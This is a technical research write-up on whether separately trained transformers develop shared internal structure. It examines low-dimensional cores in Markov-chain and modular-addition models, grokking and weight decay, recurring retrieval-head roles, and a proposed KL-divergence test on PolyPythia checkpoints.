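### Shared structure in a first-order Markov chain

Schiffman trained three one-layer transformers with different seeds on a Markov chain over four tokens. Each token is followed by itself with probability 0.75 and otherwise by the next token in a fixed cycle. The best possible accuracy is 75 percent, and all three models reached 74.8 percent. Each had a three-dimensional core within its 64-dimensional activations. Keeping only the core left accuracy at 74.8 percent, and removing it lowered accuracy to between 24 and 26 percent.

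The cores pointed in almost unrelated directions, with angles of 76 to 89 degrees between them, as we would expect if each network's orientation were arbitrary. Schiffman's measure of overlap was about 0.03, while for randomly chosen three-dimensional subspaces of a 64-dimensional space it would average $3/64$, or about 0.05.

Schiffman compared the information in the cores using canonical correlation analysis. This method finds the combination of coordinates in one core that correlates best with a combination in the other, then finds further pairs that are uncorrelated with the earlier ones. The three correlations averaged about 0.98, but the controls show that only the third is good evidence of agreement.

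| Subspaces compared | First correlation | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cores of the three trained models | 0.999 | 0.999 | 0.93–0.96 |
| Cores extracted from untrained models | 0.90 | 0.79 | 0.45 |
| Random subspaces | 0.89 | 0.65 | 0.16 |

The first two correlations are high even for the controls, probably because all the models read the same few tokens. With four possible tokens, the differences between them span exactly three dimensions, so any two cores that cleanly encode the latest token would match.

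This also makes another of Schiffman's results less surprising. Schiffman fitted a linear rule that predicts a core's next state from its current one. The rule's eigenvalues closely matched those of the chain's transition matrix, apart from the eigenvalue 1 that every transition matrix has. The same match would appear if the core's coordinates were just a linear encoding $M$ of the latest token, measured from its average. The best linear rule would then be $M\,T^{\mathsf T}M^{-1}$, where $T$ is the transition matrix restricted to differences between tokens, and this has the same eigenvalues as $T$ for any invertible $M$. The match is good evidence that the cores encode the latest token, but it doesn't show that the models carry out a more elaborate simulation of the chain.

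On this task, a model with the correct probabilities would get 0.82 nats of information from the previous token and none from earlier ones. An untrained model gets almost nothing from either, so learning the task means depending more on the previous token. The three models developed shared structure even though the task doesn't require that dependence to decline.

Separately trained models can therefore come to share structure without a fall in previous-token dependence. Schiffman did not measure this dependence or the attention patterns during training, and accuracy depends only on which token the model ranks most likely. So the trained models' probabilities may have varied slightly with earlier tokens, though the data gave no reason to expect this.

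The PolyPythia runs are a second counterexample. Their outputs agreed most closely when the models were predicting little more than token frequencies, before they made much use of context.

Neither example covers shared structure that holds information about earlier tokens, which a model can form only by using those tokens. Schiffman found such structure in six fully trained language models, from GPT-2 Small to the 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5. In each, a single direction largely determined whether the model chose a singular or a plural verb. In prompts such as "The key next to the cabinets", the noun just before the verb suggests the wrong form, so the model has to use the earlier subject.

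The positions of prompts along this direction correlated at 0.62 to 0.94 between model families. Reversing the direction in that example cut the probability of "is" from 0.51 to 0.01 and raised that of "are" from 0.06 to 0.75. These results show that separately trained models share the structure, but not when each model acquired it.

### Cores that form at grokking

Schiffman did follow cores through training in another task. Three two-layer transformers were trained on addition modulo 53, using half of the possible pairs. They first memorised these pairs and later learned the general rule. All three had perfect test accuracy by epoch 800, and compact cores appeared at the same point.

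As in Verma's version of this task, previous-token dependence has to fall by the time the model memorises the training pairs, and so before the core forms. In a separate set of runs, the delay between memorising and generalising was almost inversely proportional to weight decay, so ten times as much weight decay cut the delay to about a ninth. Shared structure can therefore form soon or long after the model starts to use the earlier token, depending on weight decay.

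Cores coincide exactly with grokking partly because of how they are defined. A core must preserve test accuracy when the rest of the model is removed, and removing the core must destroy that accuracy. Before grokking, the model has hardly any test accuracy to preserve or destroy. Schiffman provides more independent evidence by fitting a linear rule for what happens in the core when the answer increases by one. At grokking, the rule's eigenvalues moved onto the unit circle, which means that adding one had become a rotation.

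The three models all used rotations, but with different frequencies. A model needs only one of the 26 possible frequencies. With continued weight decay, the cores grew from about 15 to 50 dimensions by epoch 20,000 and used nearly all the frequencies. Weight decay encourages this because it penalises the sum of the squared weights. If two equally useful rotations each contribute half the output, that sum is half as large as when one contributes all of it. When Schiffman switched off weight decay after grokking, the cores stayed small.

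This growth could also change how much the models appear to agree. Each rotation needs two dimensions, so a 15-dimensional core can hold seven frequencies, and two such cores might share none. Two 50-dimensional cores with 25 frequencies each must share at least 24. A comparison at the end of training could therefore show much more agreement than one at grokking, although the models had been solving the task in the same general way since grokking.

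### Roles that recur in different heads

*Retrieval Motif Emergence in Small Transformers*, a report by an independent researcher, tracks a computation designed to depend on context. The model reads a list that pairs names with words, such as Mara with "amber" and Ivo with "cedar", then must return the word paired with one of the names. The main experiment used six models, each with two layers and two heads per layer. Three began training on shorter lists, and three trained on full-length lists throughout.

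All six runs ended with almost perfect accuracy and a second-layer head that attended to the correct word. The head whose removal did the most damage was in the first layer in five runs and in the second layer in the other. Which head filled each role varied between runs, as expected, because the numbering of heads within a layer is arbitrary when their starting weights are random.

The order of the milestones also varied. For three of the runs, the table gives the epoch at which each milestone passed the report's threshold.

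| Run | 90% accuracy | Copying by a head | Attention to the correct word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short lists first, seed 0 | 28 | 31 | 114 |
| Full lists only, seed 0 | 12 | 93 | 122 |
| Full lists only, seed 1 | 17 | 1 | 17 |

Models can therefore end up with similar roles after developing them in different orders. Slightly raising or lowering the thresholds didn't change this conclusion. A model that passes a threshold late may already have had the role, since some models solved the task while their attention scores were still rising.

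The report does not track previous-token dependence, but an earlier pilot run gives indirect evidence. The last token of every prompt is the same marker, so a model that used only that token would be right about one time in sixteen. Accuracy was 39 percent at epoch 23, only a little better than choosing at random among three listed words, and rose to 94 percent by epoch 30. The model had probably begun to use the list before it could match names to words, much as Singh and colleagues' models first learned to choose between the two labels in the context.

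The models had only four heads, so they had few ways to arrange a two-stage computation. The report notes that the recurring division of labour may reflect this constraint and may not carry over to larger transformers.

### Tracking both changes in the same runs

None of these studies measures previous-token dependence and agreement between separately trained models in the same runs. The PolyPythia checkpoints would make this possible. Let $p$ and $p'$ be the predictions of two runs, and let $\bar p(\cdot\mid a)$ and $\bar p'(\cdot\mid a)$ be their averages over all contexts that end in token $a$. Because averaging can't increase the average divergence,

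$$\mathbb E_c\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,p')\big]\;\ge\;\mathbb E_a\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\bar p\,\|\,\bar p')\big]$$

The right-hand side measures how much the runs disagree about what usually follows each token. The difference between the two sides is the disagreement that appears only when we take earlier context into account. In the four-context example, all the disagreement is of this second kind because both runs give B and D equal probability on average.

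If the runs diverge after step 256 because they learn to use earlier tokens differently, the difference between the two sides should grow at the same time as each run's conditional mutual information. If they diverge while learning token pairs, the right-hand side should grow first. PolyPythia has only two checkpoints between steps 256 and 2,000, at steps 512 and 1,000, so finding the exact order would probably require new training runs with more frequent checkpoints.
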